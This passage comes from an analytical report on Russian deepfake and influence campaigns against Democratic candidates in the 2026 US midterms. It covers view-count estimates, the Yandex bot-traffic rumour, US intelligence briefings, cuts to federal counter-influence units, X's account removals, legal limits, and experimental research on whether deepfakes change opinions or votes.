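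The *Mother Jones* figure of a few thousand covers one post, and Bloomberg found scores of clips. Multiplying that figure by the number of clips would overstate the total audience, because people who saw one clip were more likely than others to see another.

### The Talarico videos

Storm-1516 also used bots to promote the Talarico accusation, but large accounts then repeated it. Sellers names the one with more than 185,000 followers as Liberal Tear Creator. Some of those followers may be fake or inactive, as on any large account. The rest could have seen the accusation from someone they had chosen to follow, whereas Matryoshka's clips came mostly from fake or repurposed accounts.

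News reports from the same week give very different totals for the accusation's views. The lowest is 500,000. A San Antonio newspaper's report by Koithan (2026), *Covert Russian election interference group targets James Talarico with disinformation campaign*, puts the total at "close to a million", and the highest figure is 1.3 million. The reports cover different dates and different sets of posts:

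| Views | Date | What the figure covers | Original source | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500,000 | By Wednesday 21 October | Posts spreading the accusation | Straight Arrow News | Sellers |
| More than 850,000 | Within 24 hours of the first post on 20 October | The two videos | Alethea, to *The New York Times* | YAC News |
| Close to a million | Published 22 October | The deepfakes as a group | *The New York Times* | Koithan |
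| More than 1.3 million | Published by 23 October | One post | NBC News | Meduza |

The first two figures describe roughly the same period. Straight Arrow News may have added up the views earlier on Wednesday or missed some of the copies that Alethea found. The *Times* reported both Alethea's total and "close to a million", so they may be a single count that Koithan or the newspaper rounded up rather than two independent measurements.

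NBC's figure is the hardest to fit with the others, because a single post has more views than all the posts combined had a day or two earlier. If every figure is accurate, that post must have gained hundreds of thousands of views after the first day. Alethea may also have missed a widely viewed copy. Adding the four totals would count many views more than once.

X had suspended the original account by 22 October, according to the PolitiFact article that Ravitch reposted, so the post with 1.3 million views was probably a copy. Copies also explain how the total could keep rising after the suspension.

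A count that keeps growing for two or three days looks more like real sharing than Matryoshka's one-hour bursts do. The hundreds of shares that MPR News reported for some copies of the Talarico and Brown videos also outnumber all the interactions on the most popular celebrity posts of early September. This doesn't prove that the views were real, because the bots that shared the first Talarico post could also have inflated later counts, and no one has published engagement figures for the post with 1.3 million views.

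The number of Texans who saw the accusation was certainly lower than these totals. Even if each of the 1.3 million views had come from a different registered voter in Texas, that post would have reached about 7% of the state's roughly 18 million registered voters. Some of its viewers must have lived outside Texas, and some will have seen it more than once.

For the false newscasts about Sherrod Brown and Troy Jackson, the coverage gives no view totals to set beside Talarico's.

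### What only X can measure

X's own records should contain most of the information missing from its public view counter. The company can tell how many separate accounts saw a post, roughly where their users were, how long each of them watched, and which accounts it later suspended as bots. From this, X could work out how many apparently real users in Texas watched the Talarico videos for more than a few seconds.

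The public sees only a small part of this. For example, X showed that the account posing as Zyon Lewis had signed up from Romania, according to NewsGuard's findings in the PolitiFact article. But X offers no similar information about the people who saw the account's accusation, so an outsider cannot tell whether a thousand views came from Dallas or from a server in another country.

When X removes a post, the public view count disappears too. Lead Stories saved a copy of the original Talarico post on 21 October, while the account was still visible. An archived page preserves what the account posted, but it can record the view count only at the time it is saved. Researchers need several counts over time to tell a sudden burst of views from steady growth, and they cannot collect them once the post is gone.

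Researchers also count only the copies they find. They can search for the text of a post or the names of accounts they already follow, but they may miss a clip that someone downloads and uploads again with a new caption. Matryoshka's September videos also appeared on Bluesky, and people can share clips in private messages, where outsiders can't count them. X's view counts exclude those viewers, as well as people who heard about the fakes only from news reports or from chatbots that repeated the accusation against Talarico.

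The true audience could be smaller than the published figures suggest, because bots and repeat views inflate them, or larger, because the figures omit some copies of the videos. Inflation looks like by far the bigger problem for the celebrity posts that Bloomberg described. For the Talarico accusation, the published evidence does not show which effect is larger.

### The Yandex claim

In October a rumour spread that Ukraine had accidentally run an experiment on Russia's bots by bombing the computers that ran them. Ukrainian drones had struck three data centres of Yandex, Russia's main search company, in less than a week. They hit Sasovo on the night of 7 October, Kaluga (Yandex's largest centre) on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. Sasovo housed two of the company's three AI supercomputers. *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), a running check of the rumour by America 2.0, a newsletter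 on Russian information warfare, says the damage disrupted more than 80 cloud services, as well as payments, food delivery and ride-hailing.

On 11 and 12 October, social media users shared a chart in which "bot traffic" from Yandex's network fell almost to zero. Many took it as proof that the strikes had silenced Russia's propaganda accounts. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also said the strikes had crippled pro-Kremlin bots.

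The chart's data came from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites and publishes statistics about it. The figure counts web page requests that Cloudflare considers "likely automated". Search engines send enormous numbers of these requests through crawlers, which are programs that visit pages to index them. The figure for Yandex's network closely tracked requests from Yandex's own crawler. When the data centres failed, the crawler made fewer requests and the line on the chart fell.

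The word "bot" can mean a crawler, which fetches web pages, or a fake account, which posts on X. The chart does not count posts, reposts or views on X. Researchers who track Russian bot networks made this point to RFE/RL. *The Verge*, an American technology site, found that automated traffic from Russia as a whole looked normal. A second chart, which linked Russian bots to the far-right German party AfD, circulated without a source. A Czech member of the European Parliament who had shared it later said he should have checked it more thoroughly.

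The propaganda accounts may have posted less after the strikes, even though the chart measures something else. A proper test would count posts by known accounts before and after the strikes and compare the change with their normal weekly variation. As of 12 October, America 2.0 had found no post count or platform report showing a drop, and no credible evidence that Matryoshka or Storm-1516 relied on Yandex's servers. It rated the claim's credibility as low.

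Both networks remained active after the strikes, though the strikes may have inconvenienced some of the people behind the campaigns. Storm-1516 released the Talarico videos nine days after the Vladimir strike and the false newscast about Brown six days after that. NPR reported on 23 October that Russian operatives were still making celebrity fakes.

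## What US intelligence reported, and how government and X responded

On 21 October 2026, the day after Storm-1516 posted its videos about James Talarico, two senior Democrats in Congress described a classified US intelligence assessment of foreign influence on the midterms. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on its House counterpart, said Russia was again working against their party. The public has only their account of the assessment and a few remarks by other officials.

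### The October assessment

Congress received the assessment in the days before Warner and Himes spoke. *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation* (Landay, 2026), a Reuters report, describes it as a briefing that the two men had requested from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Other outlets describe a written report. Warner said that Russia, "similar to prior occasions, is going after Democrats". Himes called Russia's conduct "the same old, same old" and described a mixture of messages meant to create chaos, including advice not to trust voting machines.

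Warner added that Moscow uses AI tools to spread its messages faster and aim them at Americans more precisely, according to vlasti.net, a Ukrainian news site that summarised Politico's report. Any politician in either party who supports Ukraine could be a target.

Matishak reports that Himes said the assessment also covered influence efforts by China, Iran and North Korea. Both lawmakers stressed that it had found no country trying to hack election systems or tamper with votes.

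NPR reports that Russia "opposes" Ukraine's backers among Republicans as well as Democrats, while Meduza says only that the lawmakers believe Russia "could target" both. Neither statement means that Russia has run a campaign against Republicans. In late September, Torres noted that every documented example attacked Democrats. The fakes about Talarico, Sherrod Brown and Troy Jackson a month later did too.

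### How much the lawmakers' account proves

Unlike the declassified assessments of earlier elections, Warner and Himes gave no confidence levels. Himes said they could not describe the misinformation because that material was classified. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agencies had intercepted orders from Moscow or had mostly relied on the same posts as Graphika and Clemson University.

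Both speakers were also Democrats, and a warning about the Russian campaign two weeks before the vote could help their party. But Republicans on the two committees have access to the same intelligence and could easily have exposed a false description.

A spokesman for Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee, accused Warner and Himes of releasing details selectively, according to vlasti.net, and called this a gross breach of trust at best and an attempt to deceive the public at worst. The spokesman also complained that Democrats talk readily about Russia but hardly mention China. The lawmakers replied that they had singled out Russia because of the scale of its efforts.

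In that summary, the spokesman does not deny that the assessment describes a Russian campaign against Democrats. His charge of selective disclosure suggests that the details came from the document. However, the two Democrats' choice of what to mention could make Russia look more dominant than it does in the full text. The press accounts also differ on China. Matishak writes that the assessment found China engaged in targeted influence efforts, whereas Landay quotes Himes as saying there was "no reason to believe" that China had stopped. The second version is much weaker and could be an assumption based on past behaviour.

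Nothing the two men are quoted as saying shows that the assessment covers the celebrity videos, whatever Meduza's headline implies.

The Talarico videos raise the same problem. Landay's report makes clear that Warner was citing news reports when he said that Talarico and Jon Ossoff were "being dinged" by AI advertisements, although the remark sounded like a leak from the classified briefing. The timing also suggests that the briefing was not his source, because Storm-1516 posted the videos on 20 October, by which time the agencies had probably finished writing.

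The finding about hacking has the most support. US officials had told *The New York Times* the same thing in September. In July, House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) cited testimony to their committee that there was "no credible information" of foreign intent or capability to affect election infrastructure. Warner and Himes had a political reason to stress the point, because they feared that President Trump would blame foreign hackers if his party lost. They had asked Clayton and CIA director John Ratcliffe to be available on Election Day in case he did. Himes said he could then at least say on television that no briefing had supported the claim.

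### What other officials said

Seven months earlier, at a Senate hearing on 18 March, Clayton's predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, said the intelligence agencies had identified no foreign threat to the midterms (Zengerle, Chiacu and Landay, Reuters, 2026). Warner pointed out that the agencies' annual threat assessment had left out foreign election interference for the first time since 2017. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, he said the omission did not mean that the threat had gone. He said the agencies were "no longer being allowed to speak honestly about it".

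By September, US intelligence had concluded in classified assessments that the Kremlin had authorised a new online campaign to widen divisions among Americans. NV, summarising *The New York Times*, dates those assessments only to "recent months". Moscow may have approved the campaign after March, so the assessments do not prove Gabbard wrong.

This account, which comes from anonymous officials, is the most direct official evidence that the Russian state was involved in 2026. Graphika and Clemson University could trace the videos only to networks, whereas the agencies apparently found that the Kremlin had authorised a campaign. Nobody has published evidence linking that campaign to those networks, so it could include Matryoshka, Storm-1516, both or neither.

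The same officials told the *Times* that the campaign looked less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones. Torres says this was partly because Moscow was occupied with the war in Ukraine and regards midterms as less important than presidential elections. The officials spoke in September, before Storm-1516 began attacking Senate candidates, so their judgement may have changed by the end of October.

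They also said that Russia wanted chaos more than victory for either party. Warner put more emphasis on the harm to Democrats. Both descriptions can be true, because false accusations against Democrats can spread distrust and damage the party at once. But a Russian operator mainly seeking chaos would also have good reason to smear some Republicans, and the published fakes do not show such smears.

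American officials were tracking at least one more Russian operation, called Doppelganger. It is run by the Social Design Agency, the contractor whose leaked files also mention Storm-1516's campaigns. In October, the private company Alethea found that Doppelganger was producing a stream of posts about the collapse of support for Israel in both American parties. According to InternetUA, officials familiar with the intelligence reports told the *Times* that they did not know of that campaign, but had noticed the contractor becoming more active before the midterms.

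The White House said much more about voting systems than about fake videos. NOTUS's *Jim Himes Sounds the Alarm on Potential Trump Interference in the Midterms* reports that Trump used a prime-time address in July to claim that the American election system had vulnerabilities. When Warner and Himes spoke in October, neither the White House nor Clayton's office immediately responded to Reuters. Trump had recently eased sanctions on Russia and was pressing Ukraine to stop fighting, which gave the administration a diplomatic reason to keep quiet, but no published evidence shows that it kept quiet for that reason.

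Clayton's record is mixed. At his nomination hearing in July, Democrats worried that he would use the post to undermine election security (Burnett, 2026, *National Intelligence nominee Jay Clayton faces questions over potential election interference*). By October, Warner and Himes were reporting that Congress had better access under him (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). Their praise is credible because they belong to the party that had doubted him, but better access for Congress did not give voters more information.

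### The wait for an official review

Congress requires the intelligence agencies to review foreign activity after federal elections, but the public may wait a long time for the result. ODNI released the review of the 2022 midterms about a year after the vote. The agencies finished their review of the 2024 election in 2025, but it was still classified in September 2026, when *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) described it, citing anonymous sources. The sources said that Russia had run the most significant influence campaign, to help Trump and hurt Kamala Harris, and that no adversary had successfully interfered.

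An executive order that Trump signed in 2018 sets a shorter deadline for the first step, giving the director of national intelligence 45 days after an election to assess foreign interference. If the order still applies, the assessment of the 2026 midterms is due by 18 December, though the order does not require the government to publish it.

### The federal units that were cut

Federal officials had been quicker to speak in 2024. When a fake video of a Haitian immigrant voting twice in Georgia appeared that autumn, ODNI, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) blamed Russia the next day. CISA, the Department of Homeland Security agency that helps states protect their election systems, did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the Talarico and Brown videos in late October 2026, MPR News reported.

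In between, the Trump administration had closed or shrunk most of the federal units that worked on foreign influence:

| Unit | What happened in 2025 | The administration's reason |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February | To free staff for more pressing work and prevent abuse of prosecutors' powers |
| CISA's work on election disinformation | CISA put the staff on leave in February, and soon afterwards stopped paying for a centre that shared cyber warnings with election offices | CISA had strayed from its mission by dealing with misinformation |
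| State Department office on foreign information manipulation | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April | It had helped to silence Americans |
| ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center | Gabbard announced in August that she would scale it back and move its main functions elsewhere | It duplicated other agencies' work, and the Biden administration had used it to justify suppressing speech |

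The administration's main argument was about free speech. Before 2025, federal officials had regularly talked to social media companies about false posts, and conservatives said this pressure led the companies to remove lawful opinions. The Talarico case shows why it is hard to separate Russian posts from Americans' speech. Storm-1516 seeded the video, but accounts with large followings repeated it, and real Americans may run some of them. An official who asks X to act against the Russian post may also be asking it to act against Americans' posts about it.

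The argument is much weaker against public warnings. In 2024, the three agencies told voters where the Georgia video came from, and voters could still watch it and disagree. A similar statement about Talarico would not have removed any posts, and it would have given the attribution to Storm-1516 some official support.

Democrats objected to the cuts well before the celebrity videos appeared. In September 2025, Senators Mark Warner and Alex Padilla wrote to Gabbard to ask whether she had told spy agencies to stop disclosing foreign attempts to sway elections, as Defense One (2025) reported. Their letter did not establish that she had done so. Warner's office (2025) said the senators also wanted a briefing by 10 October and an explanation of her unsupported claims about voting machines.

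The dispute intensified in January 2026, after Gabbard attended an FBI search of an election centre in Fulton County, Georgia. The next day, Warner and Himes wrote in a letter that she had "puzzlingly sought to dismantle" parts of the intelligence community that identify and counter foreign election threats (quoted in *Top Intelligence Committee Democrats Demand Answers on Gabbard's Presence in Fulton County*, Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Himes and Warner (2026) also asked what work intelligence staff had done on the 2020 election in the past year. In other words, they feared that the agencies had moved from watching foreign governments to re-examining an election Trump had lost.

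Two months later, The Record reported that critics had pointed to cuts at CISA and to the lack of a chief at the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which evidently still existed in some form. In a speech covered by AP's *Democrats allege spy agency work is being undermined and politicized under Trump*, Warner said deep cuts had shut down efforts against foreign disinformation and weakened cyber defences.

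Some members of Congress, in a letter published by Congresswoman Ross's office, asked the Justice Department and CISA to examine Russian tactics in the Moldovan and Armenian elections and judge whether the same threats could reach American voters. Moldova was a sensible choice because pro-Russian propagandists had used a Cameo video against its president in 2023.

### Warnings that did not reach election officials

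Local election offices run American elections, and they depend on federal agencies to tell them what foreign governments are doing. In May 2026, Senator Mark Warner pressed the Department of Homeland Security over reports that states no longer received the same cybersecurity and protection support, according to Route Fifty's *Senator warns CISA election security pullback could leave midterms vulnerable* (2026). In June, he and two other senators complained about poor coordination with election officials, according to *Warner, Padilla, Peters Demand Answers on Election Security Preparations* (2026), from Warner's office.

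On 15 October, less than three weeks before the vote, US intelligence officials tried to hold a closed briefing on threats to the midterms. InternetUA's summary of the *Times* says they could not set up a secure video link with the election staff. Such briefings had been routine before earlier elections, but this would have been the first in more than two years. An American official confirmed that a technical fault had postponed the briefing and hoped to hold it the following week.

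The failed call probably did little harm in itself, since these briefings usually give local officials background rather than intelligence they must act on immediately. The gap of more than two years matters more, because officials who have never met their federal contacts may not know who to call when a fake appears.

The day before the call, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that federal cooperation with states and industry was weakening while AI made deceptive messages cheaper to produce. On 1 November, CNN reported that the channels for passing on warnings about foreign threats were "at their weakest since the 2016 vote" (quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026). CNN had interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts, so the criticism did not come only from Democratic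 politicians. The experts said US intelligence was still tracking Russia, China and Iran, but that cuts had made it hard to tell election officials what it found.

Better channels would have helped only a little against the videos in this campaign. A Texas county clerk could not have refuted the story about Talarico, because clerks have no special knowledge of what happened in a San Antonio classroom in 2012. But a clerk would be the best person to refute a fake about ballots, having seen the local ballots and knowing where they are stored. Researchers expected fakes of that kind around Election Day.

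### What X removed

X announced on 14 October that it had blocked 13,000 accounts belonging to three separate influence operations, backed by Iran, Russia and China. The accounts had posted about American politics and targeted candidates and public figures across the political spectrum, according to InternetUA. InternetUA did not report how many of the accounts were Russian, whether any belonged to Matryoshka, or how many similar accounts X had missed, so the figure does not show how much of the activity X stopped.

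Six days later, Storm-1516 posted the Talarico videos from an account that the earlier sweep had missed. The account had been unused since September. Platforms usually find networks by what their accounts do, such as posting the same file at the same moment, so an account that has never posted is hard to detect this way.

NPR reports that by late the next day, 21 October, X had suspended the account that first posted the Talarico videos and one of the three large accounts that had reshared the claim. The other two had taken down their posts, but NPR does not say whether X told them to.

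By then, much of the audience had already seen the accusation. It drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, though some may have come from bots.

X also removed the first posts of the Brown newscast and suspended the users for breaking its rules, but copies of both sets of videos survived, as MPR News reported. X has to recognise a copy to remove it, which is harder when someone crops the picture, changes the caption or records the screen with a phone. Some people also share a fake to condemn it, so automatically deleting every copy would remove warnings too.

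X could also have reduced the harm by labelling the surviving copies as fabricated. A label appears with the post, so it reaches viewers who wouldn't look for a fact check on another website. None of the reports on the Talarico videos says whether X did this.

### What the law can reach

Haya Akbik, the former intern whose picture appeared in the Brown video, called on Congress to regulate such material. By the end of 2025, Congress had not passed a general law against deepfakes in elections, but many states had, and Texas was among the first.

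A 2019 Texas law makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. It defines a deepfake video as one made to deceive that appears to show a real person doing something they did not do. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. On its face, the law closely fits the Talarico videos, which appeared 14 days before the vote and showed a real man, Zyon Lewis, making an accusation he never made. The September celebrity clips fall outside the 30-day period, which began on 4 October.

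Laws like this face a constitutional problem even when the forger is American. The First Amendment protects parody and much false political speech, and in 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on those grounds. Separately, Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents people from suing platforms such as X over what their users post.

The wording of the law hardly matters against operators in Russia. Texas prosecutors would first have to identify a suspect, and researchers have tied the videos to a network without naming the people who made them. Even if prosecutors identified a Russian citizen, Russia's constitution would bar extradition. Federal prosecutors faced the same barrier in 2018, when they charged 13 Russians over the Internet Research Agency's campaign against the 2016 election. They used ordinary laws on conspiracy, fraud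 and identity theft, so they did not need a deepfake law. None of the 13 had stood trial in the United States by the time Yevgeny Prigozhin, the best-known defendant, died in 2023.

Without arresting anyone, the US government can freeze a contractor's American assets, forbid Americans to do business with it, and seize web domains registered with American companies. The Social Design Agency is under US sanctions, and in September 2024 the Justice Department seized 32 domains used by Doppelganger. Two years later, Alethea found the same operation targeting the midterms. Such measures make a campaign more expensive, but a contractor paid in Moscow can register new domains within days.

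US prosecutors have a better chance against people in the United States who are paid to spread the material. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work at the direction of a foreign government, or of certain others abroad, to register with the Justice Department. An influencer who knowingly took Russian money to post the Talarico video could face charges for failing to register. Prosecutors would have to prove that the influencer acted wilfully, which is difficult if a middleman offered $100 and never mentioned Russia.

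## Whether such videos change opinions or votes

A month after the election, no published study or poll appears to have measured whether the Matryoshka and Storm-1516 videos changed anyone's vote. The nearest evidence comes from a study of Russian posts in 2016 and from experiments in which researchers showed people deepfakes and asked what they thought. Watching a false accusation can clearly lower people's opinion of a politician, but it is much less certain that enough voters watched these videos to matter.

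An ordinary opinion poll would probably not detect the effect of even the most successful fake. If the accusation against James Talarico reached 7% of registered voters in Texas, a generous estimate based on its view count, and turned one in 20 of them against him, his support would fall by about a third of a percentage point (0.07 × 0.05 = 0.0035). A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so nobody could tell that drop from chance.

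Comparing voters who say they saw the video with those who say they didn't would not by itself show whether it changed votes. Large right-wing accounts spread the accusation, and many of their followers probably opposed Talarico already. Those followers would be less likely to vote for him whether or not the video had persuaded them.

### The election results

Talarico beat Ken Paxton and became the first Democrat since 1988 to win a Senate election in Texas, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*. Roy Cooper, whom Matryoshka had also attacked, won in North Carolina. These results show only that any damage from the smears was too small to make either man lose. Talarico might have won by more without the videos, or a backlash against them might have helped him.

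Many other factors could explain the Texas result. *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* (Radcliffe, 2026) cites unease about Paxton's scandals among moderate and college-educated Republicans, and Talarico's appeal to churchgoers. Texas had also been changing for years, and the Democrat Beto O'Rourke lost a Senate race there by only 2.6 points in 2018. Democrats did well across the country in 2026, so part of the swing was national.

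Comparing the candidates whom the Russian networks attacked with those they ignored would not show whether the videos changed opinions or votes. The operators seem to have chosen races that could decide control of the Senate, and both parties also concentrate their money and best candidates on such races.

Comparing the ballots Ohioans cast before and after the false newscast about Sherrod Brown appeared on 26 October would probably not show whether it changed votes. Ohioans had been voting for more than two weeks by then, but people who vote early tend to differ from those who wait, including in which party they support. The two groups would probably have voted differently even without the newscast.

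American campaigns were also using AI on a far larger scale. They and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, according to a count in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Many used AI only to replace stock footage, but *Fortune*'s *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) mentions a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. If an AI-made video turned a Texan against a candidate, the video could therefore easily have been American.

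### Russian posts on Twitter in 2016

The best study of real voters is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), which covers the agency's campaign before the 2016 election. Its subjects were 1,496 Americans who had shared their Twitter account names. A polling company surveyed them in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected the posts from every account these people followed and picked out those from accounts Twitter had identified as Russian.

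The researchers estimated from their sample that 32 million American users could have seen at least one post from the agency. But 1% of the participants accounted for 70% of all exposures to Russian posts. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who were likely to vote for Donald Trump anyway.

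Russian posts were also a small part of what people saw about politics. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant's feed contained about four a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing Russian posts and changes in people's views on eight policy issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. They estimated that the posts lowered Trump's vote among the participants by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

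That interval makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, so a shift near the top of the range could matter in a very close state. The researchers also warn that they could not assign Russian posts to people at random, and that they knew which posts appeared in a person's feed but not which ones the person read.

If a campaign that reached tens of millions of feeds over eight months had no detectable effect, a Matryoshka celebrity clip with a few thousand real viewers is unlikely to have had one. The study is a weaker guide to the Talarico accusation because it did not examine images or videos, and it covered a contest between two candidates nearly every voter already had an opinion about. A shocking claim about a less familiar Senate candidate might have more effect on the people it reaches.

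### Video, audio and text

Barari, Lucas and Munger tested the common assumption that a fake video is more dangerous than a false written story because viewers trust their own eyes. Their study, *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, used deepfakes they had made with a professional actor.

*Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a survey of 5,724 Americans in the autumn of 2020. Participants looked at an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about that year's Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. The scandal deceived 42% of those who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it as text. The video made people think worse of Warren, but not significantly more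 than the audio, the text or an ordinary attack ad did.

This result suggests that Storm-1516 might have misled about the same share of its audience with a well-written false article. Deepfakes can still do harm, since a false claim that deceives four in ten people is a serious problem in any format. A video may also be better at getting people to stop scrolling, which the experiment did not test, and voice cloning has improved a great deal since 2020.

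In a second experiment, participants had to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos, and found the outrageous ones much easier to spot. About 89% recognised a fake in which President Trump announced his resignation, but only 21% recognised one in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about taxes. Matryoshka's claim that Democrats are paedophiles is closer to the Trump fake, and its Jamie Lee Curtis clip about transgender policy is closer to the Clinton one, so the Curtis clip was probably more believable. People who aren't looking for fakes may notice fewer of either kind.

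A smaller Irish study found deepfakes slightly more effective. Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked an undergraduate with no special training to make damaging fakes about two politicians, then tested them on 443 people (Hedrih, 2025, *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*). Afterwards, 6% of those who had read a fake story as text "remembered" the invented event, compared with 14% for audio or video and 25% for a better-quality fake that the student had made with a paid service.

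The effect on voting intentions was inconsistent. A fake video of Simon Harris, now Ireland's deputy prime minister, made with a paid service, reduced participants' willingness to vote for him by 23%, and an audio-only version reduced it by 31%. The fakes of Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader, had no effect. These results are not a good basis for predicting what happened in Texas, because the fakes affected voting intentions for only one of the two politicians and the effect was measured minutes after people watched.

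None of these experiments tested Matryoshka's main format, in which a film star renounces a whole party. A viewer who believed the fake Julia Roberts video would conclude only that an actress had changed her mind about the party. That seems a weaker reason to change a vote than a scandal involving the candidate, but the experiments do not show whether it is.

### Damage from videos that viewers doubt

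A deepfake can hurt its target even when viewers suspect that it is fake. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Over a week in 2021, participants saw either a genuine political address or a manipulated one. In the American fake, the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi appeared to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol, while in the Dutch one a moderate Christian Democrat appeared to give an extremist speech against immigrants.

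Participants found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches, but still thought worse of the politicians after watching the fakes. Opinions fell most among people who had supported the politician beforehand. Fact-checks made the videos even less believable but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, so the timing of the 2026 fakes matters. Storm-1516 posted the Talarico videos two weeks before election day, so the harm to his reputation could have worn off among people who voted on 3 November. The Brown newscast appeared eight days before the vote, and the one about Troy Jackson in Maine appeared no more than six days before it. People who voted early might have done so while the story was still fresh.

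But the participants in this experiment saw the fake only once or twice and heard no more about it from the researchers. A Texan might have seen the accusation repeatedly and then read about it in the newspaper. In the American part of the study, a second viewing increased the damage without making the video more believable.

### Warnings before the video

If fact-checks come too late, a label on the video might work better. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, a fictional local official confessed to taking a bribe, and in the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to having eaten meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

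The researchers then asked whether the person was guilty and why. The table gives the share of participants who answered yes and cited what they had seen in the video. The control group in the first two experiments watched a version in which background noise covered the confession.

| Experiment | Deepfake without a warning | Deepfake with a specific warning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
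| 2: bribe | 86.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3: eating meat | 87.5% | 56.0% | None |

The warning had a substantial effect, but about half of those who read it still relied on the confession, including some who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still used the video to conclude that the official was guilty.

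These figures may overstate the problem for a real election. The official, the bribe and the video were all fictional, so some participants may have answered as they would about a film, where a character can be guilty even though everyone knows he is played by an actor. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule this out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to Storm-1516's method by using a deepfake of an accuser instead of a deepfaked confession. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in Britain read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched an AI-generated woman, apparently on a local podcast, say she had seen a politician called Christian Whittaker at the wheel. Storm-1516 used almost the same plot in 2024, when its actor falsely accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run.

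The video made people much more likely to think Whittaker guilty. A warning that it was probably a deepfake reduced this effect but did not remove it. In the second experiment, the researchers introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. When people got both the warning and the unflattering introduction, the video still had about half the influence it had with the doctor and no warning.

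The researchers suggest that people keep relying on a false accusation because rejecting it leaves part of the story unexplained. Someone drove the car, and the participants had no other suspect. If that is right, corrections may have worked better for Talarico. The fake video was the only reason to think anyone had committed a crime, so a voter who rejected it had no crime left to explain.

Participants also saw the warning for at least five seconds immediately before the video, whereas most people on X would have seen a fact-check later or not at all. Whittaker had no party and no record. In Texas, loyal Democrats had a reason to doubt the accusation and loyal Republicans were not going to vote for Talarico anyway, so a video could sway fewer people.

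Studies of AI labels on other kinds of political messages have had mixed results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) combines several experiments and reports that short warnings reduced how much AI changed people's attitudes. In another experiment, reported by the psychology news site PsyPost, labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, even though 92% of participants believed the label. A label gives viewers a much better reason to disregard a fake video of a witness than to disregard a policy argument, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, but the video is worthless as evidence if the witness never spoke.

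### From an experiment to an election

Experimenters make sure that people watch the video, but an influence operation has to find its own viewers. A rough estimate of its effect therefore has to start with the real audience:

votes changed = voters who saw the video × share who believed it × share of believers who changed their vote

Suppose that 5,000 voters saw a celebrity clip, that it deceived 42% of them, the same share as the Warren video, and that one in 20 of those deceived changed their vote. The clip would have changed about 105 votes nationwide. Under the same assumptions, the Talarico accusation would have changed 6,300 votes if 300,000 Texas voters saw it. In an election with ten million voters, 6,300 people switching from one candidate to the other would move the margin by about 0.13 percentage points.

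All of these numbers except the 42% are invented, and researchers know least about the share of believers who change their vote. But the audience matters more than the quality of the fake. Even if the celebrity clip had deceived all its viewers, it would have changed only 250 votes.

### What AI adds for the propagandists

AI may help an influence operation mainly by letting it produce more content. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. The site had published more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated its false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

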